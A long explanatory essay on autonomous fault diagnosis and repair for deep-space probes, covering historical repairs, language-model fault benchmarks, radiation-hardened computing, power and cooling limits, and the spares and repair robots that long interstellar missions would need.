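A bad pressure sensor is the most likely cause so far, but the software can also check the temperature of the thruster's nozzle. Gas cools as it expands, so a leak through the valve should chill the nozzle. The nozzle's thermometer reads cold. A bad pressure sensor or a leaking tank could now explain the readings only if that thermometer had failed too. If the chance of that failure is also 1 in 1,000, the probability that the valve is leaking rises above 99 per cent.

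The software closes a second valve nearer the tank and switches to another set of thrusters. If the pressure stops falling, the diagnosis is supported. If the reading keeps falling, more than one part must have failed, and the software must run the diagnosis again. It should then rank a pressure sensor fault above a tank fault, because a drifting sensor was 20 times as likely beforehand. A simple low-pressure rule would have responded only after much of the gas had gone, and ordinary safe mode might have let the leak continue while the craft waited for instructions from Earth.

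The method can identify combinations of known failures that nobody listed beforehand, but it can't identify a failure that the model leaves out. Engineers often give each part an "unknown fault" state, so that the software can at least stop using a part whose failure it can't identify. Models also take a lot of work to build. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* (2026) describes an effort to link fault management to the models engineers use to design a mission.

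### Repairs by people on Earth

In April 1991, controllers told the Jupiter probe Galileo to open its umbrella-like main antenna, but some of the ribs stuck. Engineers spent nearly two years trying to free them. They turned the antenna towards and away from the Sun to make the metal expand and shrink, and pulsed its motors more than 13,000 times. When this failed, they worked on getting more data through a small antenna instead. They wrote data-compression software, sent it to Galileo in 1995 and 1996, and improved the receiving stations on Earth. These changes raised the small antenna's rate from roughly 10 bits a second to as many as 160, compared with the 134,000 planned for the main antenna, and compression let each bit carry more information. Galileo still met about 70 per cent of its scientific goals.

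Onboard software could have tried the heating and the motor pulses, since both need only ordinary commands. It could not have upgraded the dishes on Earth, and no program of that time could have written the compression software. A current AI model could write it, but the craft would then have to test new code on the computer it needs to keep operating.

Deep Space 1 lost its only star tracker on 11 November 1999, six months after the Remote Agent experiment. It could still find the Sun, but could not measure how far it had turned around the line to the Sun, so it could not aim its main antenna. Engineers had the craft rotate slowly about that line, listened for the antenna's beam to sweep past Earth, and worked out when to stop the turn. This gave them a fast link in January 2000. They then wrote software to find stars in pictures from the science camera, which covered a much smaller patch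 of sky than the star tracker. The craft was using this software by June.

Livingstone could recommend a spare unit, but Deep Space 1 had no spare star tracker. The fix was to use the camera to measure the positions of stars. To do this on its own, software would have needed a model showing that the camera could take these measurements, and would then have had to write and test the code. Engineers could have supplied the model before launch, but the code took months of skilled work. Simpler substitutions are more feasible. Stahl reports that scientists have shown how AI could limit the damage to the InSight lander's data if one of its wind sensors failed.

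Voyager 1's memory fault began on 14 November 2023. The craft still accepted commands, but sent back only a repeating pattern of ones and zeros, as Scientific American describes. The repair went as follows:

- The team came to suspect the computer that packages data for transmission. On 1 March 2024 they sent it a "poke", a command to jump to another point in its program.
- The reply arrived on 3 March. According to EEJournal, an engineer with the Deep Space Network decoded it and found a copy of the computer's memory. The copy showed that about 3 per cent of the memory was damaged.
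- The team traced the damage to one failed chip. No free space was large enough for the lost code, so they split it up, stored the pieces in different places and corrected every reference to the old locations.
- On 18 April they sent the part that packages engineering data. Two days later they could read the craft's condition again, as JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth* (2024) describes.
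- Two instruments resumed sending scientific data on 17 May, according to Sky & Telescope.

The team went 158 days without readable data. A round trip took 45 hours, so the two exchanges that produced the memory copy and the first fix took less than four of those days. The team spent most of the time working out what was wrong. Long diagnoses are common with hard faults. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (2026) notes that a diagnosis can take days or even months, and that people sometimes have to go back to the original design documents.

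Onboard software could have made this repair more easily than the other two. A computer can test its memory by writing a value to each location and reading it back, and it can load a spare copy of a program at another location. The software would also have had direct access to the memory, which the team lacked for more than three months. But Voyager's designers would have had to fit this software into a computer with about 16 kilobytes of memory.

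Old spacecraft also keep developing new faults. In October 2026, Voyager 1 briefly fell silent in a way its team had never seen (Howell, 2026, *NASA's Voyager 1 probe bounces back from communications glitch in interstellar space*).

### The AI Space Cortex experiment

A lander on Europa would have little time for repairs from Earth. It would run on batteries, and without an orbiter to relay its signals it could contact Earth for only about 40 hours of each 85-hour orbit. If it went into safe mode just as Earth set, it would lose about 45 hours before anyone could help. In *AI Space Cortex*, Touma, Daş and colleagues (2025) tested a system for such a lander using a seven-jointed robot arm at JPL and a square metre of artificial ground.

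Their AI models chose where to dig. A vision model from Meta outlined the objects in a picture, and simple filters removed any that were the wrong size or out of reach. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI that takes in text and images, then ranked the remaining sites and explained its choices. In one test without a fault, it assessed seven sites. The arm pushed a probe into the promising ones. The probe sank 6.7 centimetres at one site and less than 2 millimetres at the others, and the arm scooped up a sample at the softest site. The run took 8 minutes 40 seconds.

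A separate model-based program called MONSID diagnosed the faults. It calculates forwards from the commands to where the scoop should be, and backwards from the measurements to what the joints must have done. This gives it more than one value for the same quantity. A lasting disagreement between these values indicates a fault, and the pattern of disagreements shows where it is. MONSID can distinguish a bad joint-angle sensor from a bad motor, but not a bent arm from a bad measurement of the scoop's position. Another sensor might allow it to distinguish those too.

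The researchers introduced only one kind of fault, a false offset in a joint-angle sensor. In the main test, they added a 30-degree offset to the scoop's wrist sensor. MONSID detected it and the arm stopped, but the sudden halt caused a second fault in the arm's controller, which the software cleared. A person then sent an extra movement command to make the misalignment visible. The system moved the arm through 38 positions, used a camera to track markers on the scoop, and estimated the offset to within about 3 degrees. It then collected and delivered the sample. Recalibration took 31 of the test's 39 minutes.

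Touma and colleagues repeated the test with similar results, but do not report how often the system recovered. In about ten calibration trials, the software corrected the offset with an accuracy of 90 to 98 per cent.

The system ran on a small desktop computer with an eight-core processor and a laptop graphics card, and needed about 8 gigabytes of RAM and 6 gigabytes of graphics memory. But GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's servers, which a lander on Europa could not use. The experiment shows that software can diagnose and correct a fault its designers prepared for, but it provides little evidence about whether a language model could diagnose an unfamiliar one.

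### Testing language models on faults

de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support*, gave three language models ten multiple-choice problems, mostly about spacecraft. The models chose correctly in 80, 60 and 50 per cent of them. With only ten problems, the best model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49 to 94 per cent. Two models chose to correct a drifting clock immediately, although the eight-minute correction would have cost more than it gained. Another kept a Titan probe's instruments at full power despite a 10 per cent shortage. Always choosing the most cautious option scored zero, so the test had no case in which maximum caution was right.

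A larger test simulated an underwater vehicle, which can also be out of contact when something breaks. Halba, Cooper and Bellingham (2026), in *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery*, ran 480 trials in which a weight inside the vehicle shifted forward and pulled its nose down. The vehicle could safely continue after a shift of 5 millimetres but had to abort after a shift of 5 centimetres.

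OpenAI's GPT-5.5 named the true cause among its top three explanations in 85 to 90 per cent of trials. It also made the right decision at least 90 per cent of the time in three of the four situations. In the fourth, the large shift during a dive, it correctly aborted in only 33 per cent of trials. The fault was partly hidden because the vehicle was supposed to be pointing down and getting deeper. A small model, gemma4, aborted in every trial, which was always right for the large shift and always wrong for the small one. Engineers need to test diagnosis and decision-making separately, because doing well at one does not guarantee doing well at the other.

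*PHOENIX* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which general-purpense language models handled one signal at a time reasonably well but failed when they had to interpret several together. The paper recommends training them further on spacecraft data. The GPT-5.5 result suggests that newer models can do better without this training, at least in a simulation where the prompt includes an engineering guide.

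*SatMend* (2026) proposes using language models on the ground to prepare software repairs for satellites that are only sometimes in contact. This might have helped Voyager 1 more than onboard AI would have, because the team spent far longer diagnosing the fault than waiting for signals.

### When a wrong diagnosis is worse than waiting

Voyager 2 shows how a sensible rule can go wrong. In April 1978, people on Earth forgot to send the craft a command for about a week. Its software took the silence to mean that the main receiver had broken and switched to the spare, which turned out to have a fault. When the software switched back, the main receiver worked for about half an hour and then failed for good. Voyager 2 has relied on the faulty spare ever since.

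Human controllers also misdiagnose faults. In June 1998, controllers of the solar observatory SOHO saw two gyroscopes disagree and turned off the one that was working. The spacecraft lost control and then power, and the controllers needed about three months to recover it. SOHO is only five light-seconds from Earth, so signal delay did not cause the mistake.

Whether to act depends on the stakes as well as the diagnosis. Let p be the probability that the diagnosis is right, W the loss from waiting if it is right, and H the harm from acting if it is wrong. Acting is better on average when:

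p > H / (H + W)

Suppose the craft with the leaking valve would lose 20 per cent of its gas by waiting. Closing the second valve is easy to undo, so H might be equivalent to losing only 1 per cent. The software should then act if its diagnosis has more than about a 5 per cent chance of being right. If the only remedy were to seal the pipe permanently, and doing so by mistake would end the mission, H would be 100 per cent. The chance would then have to be at least 83 per cent.

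This works only if p is reliable. The models that de Curtò and colleagues tested gave an average confidence of 84 per cent when right and 82 per cent when wrong, so their confidence would be almost useless for deciding when to act.

Designers therefore also limit the actions the software can take. In the AI Space Cortex, the software retries after a minor fault and pauses the work after a more serious one. If the fault is severe but repairable, it stops the arm and recalibrates it. If it can't repair the fault, it enters safe mode and requests human help. Engineers can also use one program to suggest a repair and another to approve it. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach for industrial plants, where a language model proposes an action and a separate checker tests it against rules or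 in a simulation. The checker can block a command that would drain the battery, for example, but only if its rules or simulation cover that danger.

A ship's crew can provide evidence about a fault and approve the recovery. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (2026) demonstrates this with made-up data about a possible ammonia leak. The possible causes are a real leak, a bad sensor and a harmless change in the cooling system. The software asks the crew about haze or irritation, then sends a robot to take a picture and a simulated gas reading. The crew's observations alone aren't enough to rule out a leak, because missing a real one could be deadly. The crew also decides when to begin recovery.

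Wang recommends that spacecraft handle common, well-understood faults themselves and refer unclear ones to Earth. That suits most missions in the solar system, where an answer takes hours. A probe at Proxima Centauri would wait more than eight years for an answer, so it would have to risk an uncertain repair or manage without the broken part.

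## Computers, power and radiation

The most capable AI models run in data centres, which have plentiful electricity, cooling equipment and staff to replace broken parts. The language model in the AI Space Cortex experiment also ran in a data centre. A spacecraft's computer often has to use less power than an incandescent light bulb and survive years of radiation.

### Three processors

Perseverance's main computer uses a RAD750, a radiation-hardened processor. It dates from 2001, according to Glitchwire's *NASA's HPSC processor tests 500x faster than current spaceflight computers*, and can run at 200 megahertz, though the rover runs it at 133.

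The American company Microchip and JPL are testing a successor, the High Performance Spaceflight Computing (HPSC) processor. The table compares both processors with Nvidia's B200, a data-centre accelerator (a chip built for the arithmetic that AI models need).

| | RAD750 | HPSC | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 266 million instructions a second | Up to 1 trillion 16-bit operations a second | About 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second |
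| Memory | 256 megabytes on Perseverance | Depends on the circuit board | 180 gigabytes |
| Power | About 5 W | Probably under 25 W | About 1,000 W |

The power figure for HPSC is inferred from NASA's expectation of a more than hundredfold gain in performance per watt, reported in Wind River's *Why HPSC Is a Big Deal for Space Exploration* (2026). With that gain, a chip 500 times as fast as the RAD750 would draw less than five times as much power.

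JPL's *Hello Universe* (2026) reports that the chip has run at about 500 times the performance of current hardened processors in tests that began in February 2026. The design goal was 100 times. NASA still has to qualify the chip for space and has given no completion date, according to EconoTimes' *Microchip Reports 200-krad TID Result for Spaceflight Processor* (2026).

The computation and memory a language model needs depend largely on its number of parameters, the numbers set during training. A small model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion arithmetic operations to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. The RAD750 would take at least a minute per token. The model also would not fit in the rover's memory, since it takes up 4 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter.

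HPSC could in principle produce about 60 tokens a second, but it would have to read the whole model from memory for each one. Memory that delivers 20 gigabytes a second would limit it to five tokens a second, which is fast enough to describe a picture or suggest the cause of a fault.

Stronger models are much bigger. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025 for anyone to download, has about a trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, they take up about 500 gigabytes, nearly the whole memory of three B200s.

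### What radiation does to a chip

Fast charged particles come from the Sun, from the radiation belts around planets such as Jupiter, and from beyond the solar system. When one passes through a chip, it knocks electrons loose, and the stray charge can turn a stored 1 into a 0 or the reverse. The chip still works, but one of its numbers is now wrong. In April 2010, Voyager 2 began sending garbled science data because a single bit had flipped in its memory. Engineers found the bit and reset it the next month.

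Latch-up is more dangerous. The stray charge switches on an unintended path between the power supply and ground, and the current through it can burn out the chip unless something cuts the power quickly.

Radiation also wears chips out by building up charge in their insulating layers until transistors leak current or stop switching properly. Engineers measure the total dose in rads, where one rad is 0.01 joules of energy absorbed per kilogram. Microchip rates HPSC for 100,000 rads, about 200 times a dose that would probably kill a person. EconoTimes reports that the chip has reached 200,000 rads in tests.

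How much radiation protection a mission needs depends on where it goes. A chip on the surface of Mars absorbs less than 10 rads a year, so flipped bits and latch-up matter far more there than cumulative damage. At Jupiter, the unshielded parts of NASA's Europa Clipper will absorb millions of rads, so engineers put most of its electronics inside a thick-walled aluminium vault. Months before the spacecraft's launch in 2024, they learned that some transistors might fail at lower doses than expected. NASA launched it after tests indicated that the transistors would partly recover between passes through the worst radiation.

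### Defences

Chip designers can prevent many errors by using larger transistors, extra insulation and circuits that store each bit in several places. The company Microchip sells "radiation-tolerant" parts, which withstand at least 30,000 rads, and hardened parts, which withstand more than 100,000. Shielding stops slower particles but not the fastest cosmic rays, which can create showers of new particles inside the shield.

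A spacecraft can also run three copies of a calculation and take the majority answer. If each copy has a probability p of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is:

3p² − 2p³

If three copies of a computation each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong, and so can mislead a majority vote, is about 3 in a million. Voting takes three times the computing, and it does not help if all three copies have the same software bug.

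Memory needs less duplication because error-correcting memory typically stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, which lets it repair one flipped bit in the group and detect, but not repair, two. The computer therefore regularly reads through the whole memory and corrects single errors before a second error occurs in the same group, a process called scrubbing.

If a computer has 16 gigabytes of memory and each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping on a given day, about 144 bits flip every day. Without scrubbing, about 70 groups of bits would have two wrong bits after ten years. Daily scrubbing reduces the chance of even one such group in that time to about 2 per cent. A single particle can flip several neighbouring bits, so designers place the bits of each group far apart on the chip.

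Some errors still get past these protections, such as those in the processor's own circuits. The usual remedy is to restart the computer and reload its program from a protected copy. For latch-up, a separate circuit monitors the current and cuts the power if the current rises suddenly.

### Neural networks with flipped bits

An ordinary program often crashes when a bit flips in its instructions. A neural network spreads its calculation over millions of parameters, so a small error in one of them usually has little effect. But the size of the error depends on which bit flips. In a common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of the number 0.5 changes it by about one part in eight million, while flipping the top bit of its exponent turns it into 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can overwhelm every other number in the calculation. Storing the parameters as eight-bit whole numbers limits the damage, because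 a single flip can then change a parameter by at most about half its range.

Rakin, He and Fan compared random and targeted bit flips in *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), using an image-recognition network that stored its parameters in 93 million bits. Flipping 100 bits at random lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Flipping 13 bits chosen by an attacker cut it from 69.8 per cent to 0.1 per cent, no better than guessing. Radiation flips bits at random, so the random result is the better guide to its effects. But the attack shows that a few bits matter enormously, and the longer a mission lasts, the more likely radiation is to hit one of them.

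A neural network damaged by radiation may keep giving plausible answers. A spacecraft can check for damage by calculating a checksum, a short number derived from the stored parameters, and comparing it with the checksum of the originals. It can also give the network test pictures with known answers. In a language model, each token depends on the ones before it, so a momentary error early in a diagnosis could affect the rest even after the hardware has recovered. There is little flight data on how often this happens.

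### Ordinary chips in space

Engineers can avoid the long wait for hardened processors by flying ordinary ones and accepting some errors. Perseverance already uses a fast phone chip to find its position on the map, and its slower hardened computer checks the chip's answers. Military Embedded Systems' *Hybrid space architectures* recommends a similar split for spacecraft in general, with one part built for reliability and the other for speed.

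Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) has tested ordinary servers on the International Space Station since 2017. The second version, which arrived in 2021, included a machine with a low-power graphics processor and 64 gigabytes of memory (Fernandez, 2023, *Storage in Space Enables and Accelerates*). HPE ran a language model on the station in August 2024, which it believes was the first in space, and Meta's Llama 3.2 followed in April 2025. In November 2025, the American company Starcloud put an Nvidia H100, the data-centre accelerator that preceded the B200, into orbit on a small satellite.

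These tests show that modern chips can run AI models in space. They are weaker evidence for deep space, because Earth's magnetic field deflects many of the particles that would otherwise reach a low orbit, and the station's crew can restart or replace a server.

HPE's next computer is going to the Moon on FLIP, a 480-kilogram rover made by the American company Astrolab. The rover had not launched by 16 November 2026, when Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026) gave late 2026 as the target. The computer has no fans, which would be useless without air, and sheds its heat through a radiator. ServeTheHome's *This is the Storage of Spaceborne Computer 4* (2026) found that it stores data on a small solid-state drive of a kind used in cheap desktop computers.

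FLIP is due to land near the Moon's south pole, where the radiation is nearly three times as intense as inside the space station. According to *Astrolab's FLIP rover to run first large language models on the moon* (2026), its custom-built language models will analyse data from the cameras and a laser mapper to help the rover drive safely and reduce how much it has to transmit. The computer will also run standard speed tests, the first of their kind on the Moon according to *NASA And HPE Are Launching An AI Supercomputer Straight To The Moon* (Leong, 2026). The Moon is close enough for people on Earth to check the models' advice almost at once.

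### Power and heat

Perseverance's nuclear generator turns the heat of decaying plutonium into electricity and produced about 110 W at launch. A 1 kW accelerator would need the output of nine such generators, weighing about 400 kilograms in total. The rover could instead store energy in its battery. If it had 20 W to spare around the clock, it could run the accelerator for 29 minutes a day, which might be enough to study the day's pictures and draft a plan.

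Solar panels work well near the Earth, but sunlight weakens with the square of the distance from the Sun. At 30 per cent efficiency, generating 1 kW takes about 66 square metres of panel at Jupiter and 2,200 at Neptune.

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses becomes heat. With no air or water to carry it away, a spacecraft has to radiate it into space. Each square metre of a radiator's surface sheds:

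q = εσT⁴

Here ε is the emissivity, which measures how well the surface radiates, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, or 27°C, with an emissivity of 0.9, each square metre radiates 413 W. The accelerator therefore needs 2.4 square metres of radiating surface, or a panel half that size if both sides face cold space. Running the radiator at 350 K would cut the area by nearly half, but the chips would have to be hotter than the radiator.

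A standard Nvidia server with eight B200 GPUs draws up to 14.3 kW. Powering it at that load would take 130 of the rover's generators, and cooling it would take 35 square metres of radiating surface.

### A brain-sized computer at another star

Hein and Baxter estimate that a probe with as much computing power as a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tons if engineers built it between 2050 and 2060. The calculation comes from Hein (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*:

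1. Simulating a brain takes 10²⁰ operations a second.
2. A supercomputer of the time performed 25 billion operations a second per kilogram. By 2050 this improves 100,000-fold, so the computer weighs 40 tonnes.
3. The computer uses 100 MW. Solar cells supply 1 kW per kilogram and radiators shed 1 kW per kilogram, so each weighs 100 tonnes.
4. Everything else weighs half as much as the computer, or 20 tonnes.

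The total is 260 tonnes, not counting the engine and fuel needed to get there. Further progress in computing would bring it down to dozens of tonnes by 2060.

The first two columns of figures below compare Hein's probe with one that uses 2026 servers, which weigh about 142 kilograms each. The last column is for a probe without the brain simulation, carrying one server, which is enough to run a model the size of Kimi K2. All three columns use Hein's ratios for the other parts.

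| | Brain simulation, 2050 | Brain simulation, 2026 servers | One 2026 server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 100 MW | 79 MW | 14.3 kW |
| Computer | 40 t | 790 t | 0.14 t |
| Solar cells | 100 t | 79 t | 0.014 t |
| Radiators | 100 t | 79 t | 0.014 t |
| Everything else | 20 t | 395 t | 0.07 t |
| Total | 260 t | about 1,340 t | about 0.24 t |

Today's servers already use less power for 10²⁰ operations than Hein expected for 2050. This comparison overstates their efficiency, because they reach that speed only with 16-bit numbers, while supercomputer ratings use 64-bit ones. AI models work well with the shorter numbers, though a brain simulation might not.

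The bigger change is that useful AI turned out not to need a simulated brain. The figure of 10²⁰ is also at the high end. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, thinks 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and a single B200 exceeds that. A probe that does original science might need many copies of a model working together, but a hundred servers would bring the total to only 24 tonnes.

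The ratios for the other parts are optimistic. A two-sided radiator at 300 K sheds 826 W per square metre, so to reach 1 kW per kilogram it could weigh only 0.83 kilograms per square metre, including pipes and coolant. With a more ordinary radiator of 5 kilograms per square metre and solar panels that supply 150 W per kilogram, the one-server probe would weigh about 0.4 tonnes. These totals exclude spare parts and radiation shielding.

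The difference in mass matters most for propulsion. At a tenth of the speed of light, the kinetic energy of 260 tonnes equals about 13 months of the world's electricity generation, while that of 0.4 tonnes equals about 14 hours.

Hein's probe would run its AI only in orbit close to the destination star, because solar cells produce no power between the stars. At a tenth of the speed of light, a flight to Proxima Centauri takes 42 years. Throughout the flight, a small hardened computer powered by a nuclear generator would have to monitor the probe for faults, perhaps turning on the AI computer briefly for a difficult diagnosis. A flyby probe would have little time near the star to collect power, so it would need to carry its own supply.

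Radiation would keep damaging the larger computer while it was off. At a tenth of the speed of light, hydrogen atoms in interstellar space would strike the front of the probe with about 4.7 million electronvolts each. A millimetre of aluminium would stop them, but cosmic rays would get through. Hein and Baxter list protecting the AI hardware from radiation among the neglected problems of interstellar flight. Hein doesn't expect a computer of this complexity to last without repairs, and suggests that robots could replace failed modules with stored spares.

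## Robots that repair, build and handle the unexpected

Replacing a failed computer module, as Hein suggests, is one of the easier repairs in space and may not need a robot. If a spare is already wired in, the craft can switch to it electrically. A mission needs an arm or some other machine that can grip and move things when the craft's built-in switches, valves and motors can't do the job.

### When a mission needs hands

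Engineers can work around some serious failures without physically repairing the spacecraft. In 2009 the ion engines of Japan's asteroid probe Hayabusa were failing one after another. Each engine had an ion source, which produced the thrust, and a neutraliser, which released electrons to keep the craft from building up an electric charge. Engineers ran the ion source of one engine with the neutraliser of another, and Hayabusa brought its sample back to Earth the next year. Ono and colleagues credit this to independent power supplies and a generous stock of xenon propellant.

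The backup for a part can be an identical spare or a different part that can do the same job, which is less likely to share the original's flaws. Slides on interstellar probes from the Keck Institute for Space Studies recommend weighing these two kinds of backup carefully and list self-repair among the abilities such a probe will need.

Some faults are hard to fix without hands. The mechanism that opened Galileo's antenna could not run in reverse, so engineers had fewer ways to free the stuck ribs. The InSight lander happened to have a scoop, inherited from an older design, that its planned mission did not require. The team used it to push on the stuck probe and, in May 2021, to trickle sand beside a dusty solar panel. The wind blew the grains across the panel and they carried off some of the dust, which gave the lander a little more power.

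Fixing cracks, leaks and jammed hinges usually requires this kind of contact, as does fetching a spare from storage or building something new during the mission.

### How far spares can take a mission

Suppose a craft has 100 essential parts, each with a mean life L of 1,000 years and a constant failure rate. With no spares, every part has to last for the whole flight time t:

chance of survival = (e^(−t/L))¹⁰⁰ = e^(−100t/L)

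Each part has a 95 per cent chance of lasting through a 50-year flight. But the craft needs all 100 parts, and the chance that they all last is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 per cent.

Now give each part one perfect spare that switches on automatically. The craft can then survive one failure in each position but not two:

chance of survival = [e^(−t/L) × (1 + t/L)]¹⁰⁰

This gives about 89 per cent over 50 years and less than 0.01 per cent over 500. The table adds some other cases.

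| Spares on board | Survives 50 years | Survives 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 per cent | Almost never |
| One for each part (100 in total) | 89 per cent | 0.008 per cent |
| Three for each part (300 in total) | Over 99.9 per cent | 84 per cent |
| 10 that fit anywhere | 98.6 per cent | Almost never |
| 70 that fit anywhere | Almost always | 99.7 per cent |

One spare for each part is enough for a mission of decades but almost certainly not for one of five centuries, even though the craft should expect only about 50 failures in that time. In some positions both the original part and its spare would fail, while the spares for other positions sat unused. If all the parts were identical, and a robot could put a spare wherever it was needed, 70 spares would do far better than 300 that each fit only one place.

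The sum depends on several assumptions:

- Failures are independent, so no design flaw or burst of radiation takes out a part and its spare together.
- Spares do not age in storage. If they aged as fast as working parts, the 89 per cent would fall to 79, and the 84 per cent to about 9.
- Switching always works. If it failed one time in 20, the 89 per cent would fall to 70.
- In the last two rows, the robot never breaks down.
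- Parts do not wear out, so an old part is no more likely to fail than a new one.

The last assumption is the most optimistic. In rich countries, roughly one in 1,000 people in their early thirties dies each year. If that rate stayed constant throughout life, people would live 1,000 years on average, but the risk of death rises with age. Bearings, seals and batteries also become more likely to fail as they age. A manufacturer who runs 1,000 parts for a year and sees one fail can report a mean life of 1,000 years without knowing whether any of them would last for 50.

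In theory, a 500-year mission could launch with four copies of everything and do without repair if its spares didn't age in storage. If they did age, it would need about seven copies for similar odds of success. A craft that flies for centuries therefore has a strong reason to repair its parts or make new ones.

### The repair robots of Project Daedalus

The designers of Daedalus, a British starship study from the 1970s, faced this problem when planning a flight of only about 50 years. Centauri Dreams' *Autonomy and the Interstellar Probe* (2013) reports that T. J. Grant, who wrote the study's papers on computers and repair, calculated that replacing every failed part could take up to 739 tonnes of spares, more than the ship's entire 450-tonne payload. Repairing and reusing the failed parts would cut that to about 20 tonnes.

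The ship would carry two repair robots called wardens, each weighing about five tonnes, with tools, arms and a workshop. They could also fly thousands of kilometres from the ship to take measurements away from its exhaust. Centauri Dreams expresses reluctance to risk one of only two wardens on that job.

Grant wanted 99.99 per cent of a starship's components to survive to the end of the mission. Starships have so many components that many could still fail. One Apollo mission had only two defects, which Centauri Dreams equates to a survival rate of 99.9999 per cent. That implies about two million components. A starship with that many could have about 200 failures and still meet Grant's target.

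Few of those failures would have an existing repair procedure. Grant expected the wardens to reach components that had never failed before, diagnose rare defects and invent new repairs. In one example, a warden mends a cracked beam by welding a plate over it. The plate narrows the gap beside the beam, so the warden can no longer reach some unreliable units behind it. The ship's computer would have to predict this and choose another way to fix the crack or another route to the units.

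Even with the wardens, Daedalus would need reliable parts. Grant (1981), in *In-Flight Maintenance*, took the reliability of aircraft equipment as a baseline and found that the ship needed a full repair capability, two of each vital system, and parts ten times as reliable and ten times as easy to maintain.

### What makes a robot general

To do jobs like mending the cracked beam, a robot needs spare joints, interchangeable tools, a sense of touch, and control software that can apply what it has learned to a new task.

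Describing an object's position and orientation in space takes six numbers, three for each. An arm therefore needs at least six joints to hold a tool at any position and angle within its reach. The Perseverance rover's arm has five, which was enough for the original mission, but it can't control the roll of whatever it is holding. Ono and colleagues report that when planners later wanted the arm to hand sample tubes to a lander, the lander needed a more complicated mechanism to receive them.

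An arm with seven joints can move its elbow round an obstacle while its hand stays still, and can still do many of its jobs if one joint jams. JPL's snake-like robot EELS has 30 joints. When it got stuck in sand at JPL's outdoor test ground, it switched from its usual motion to a rolling one and slithered out sideways. The Mars rover Spirit, which could only drive, got stuck in sand in 2009 and never escaped.

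Having more joints also makes it more likely that one will break. If each joint had a 2 per cent chance of failing during a mission, the chance of all 30 surviving would be only 55 per cent. If EELS could still crawl after any three joints had failed, its chance of being able to move throughout the mission would be 99.7 per cent. The spare joints are useful only if the software can adjust the robot's movement to compensate for the broken ones.

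Some researchers build robots from identical modules instead. MIT's M-Blocks are cubes that join into different shapes, and Tohoku University's MoonBot is a design for a robot that could be rebuilt on the Moon for each task. A spare module fits anywhere, as in the last two rows of the table. But every module needs its own motor, computer and sensors, and even the smallest are millimetres to centimetres across. A machine built from them is much bigger and heavier than one designed for the job. Nearly all of this work has been on Earth.

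Changeable tools let one arm dig, cut, weld or turn a screw. The arm also needs to sense force, because cameras and joints are never perfectly accurate. A stiff arm might press with 100 newtons for each millimetre it moves too far. If it pushes a plug one millimetre too far into a socket, it puts the weight of about ten kilograms on the pins. A force sensor can detect the resistance so that the software reduces the push. NASA lists force control and joints with adjustable stiffness among the robotics work at its Johnson Space Center.

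Control software is probably the hardest part. In a test that NASA described in June 2026, software from PickNik enabled a robotic arm to autonomously recognise a spacecraft hatch, turn the latch, open the door and move cargo bags between the hatch and a bin. The test took place in a laboratory on Earth with a working hatch. A warden would also have to cope with a bent latch or one it had never seen.

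### The human shape

Hatches, handrails and tools are sized for the human body, so a humanoid robot can use them unchanged. In NASA Spinoff's *Humanoid Robots Assist Assembly Lines* (2026), Kimberly Hambuchen of Johnson Space Center says NASA found the human form a good general pattern for whatever it built for people. She thinks humanoid robots could maintain a base on the Moon or Mars while it was empty. They are also fairly natural to control remotely, because their arms can copy the operator's movements. If factories on Earth buy many of them, space agencies will not have to pay for all the development.

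Many roboticists think the humanoid shape is a mistake even on Earth. RJ Scaringe, who chairs a company that builds factory robots without legs, argues in KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* that each extra direction of movement requires another motor, gearbox and electronics. He sees no use for legs or a flexible spine in a factory. The head of another robotics company recommends wheels for flat floors and four legs, perhaps with wheels on the ends, for rough ground, and doubts that anyone knows whether five is the right number of fingers. Scaringe sells a rival design, but his point about complexity applies even more strongly in space, where every joint has to survive dust, radiation and extreme temperatures.

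A two-armed Canadian robot called Dextre has replaced failed electrical units outside the International Space Station since 2011. Operators on Earth control it. Its grippers fit standard fixtures on the units, so it doesn't need fingers, and it doesn't need legs because there is no floor to walk on in orbit.

Ellery draws a similar lesson from satellite servicing. Modules with standard mechanical, electrical, optical and thermal connections are much easier for a robot to handle. If the designers of an uncrewed starship gave every module the same handle and plug, a fairly simple arm could replace any of them. The human shape makes most sense for robots at a base where people also live and work, and is of little use on a ship that never carries people.

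### What robots had done by late 2026

NASA's humanoid Robonaut 2 was on the space station from 2011 to 2018. It arrived as a head and torso with dexterous hands, and got legs in 2014. NASA wanted it to work outside while an astronaut inside controlled it like an avatar. "We never met that goal," Hambuchen told NASA Spinoff.

In July 2025 two free-flying assistants, one from Germany and one from Japan, worked together on the station for the first time by playing hide-and-seek, according to IBM's *German Japanese space agencies achieve robotics milestone aboard International Space Station* (2025). Neither has arms, so the game tested communication and navigation, not physical work.

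The next robots due on the station will depend heavily on people:

- Joy, built by the start-up Icarus Robotics, is a free-flying robot with two seven-jointed arms. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Робот JOY отработал 22 минуты в невесомости перед отправкой на МКС*, reports that it worked for 22 minutes in weightlessness ahead of a flight to the station in 2027. According to The Debrief, people on Earth will control it during its first year there, and Icarus will use the recorded movements to train software that can work by itself.
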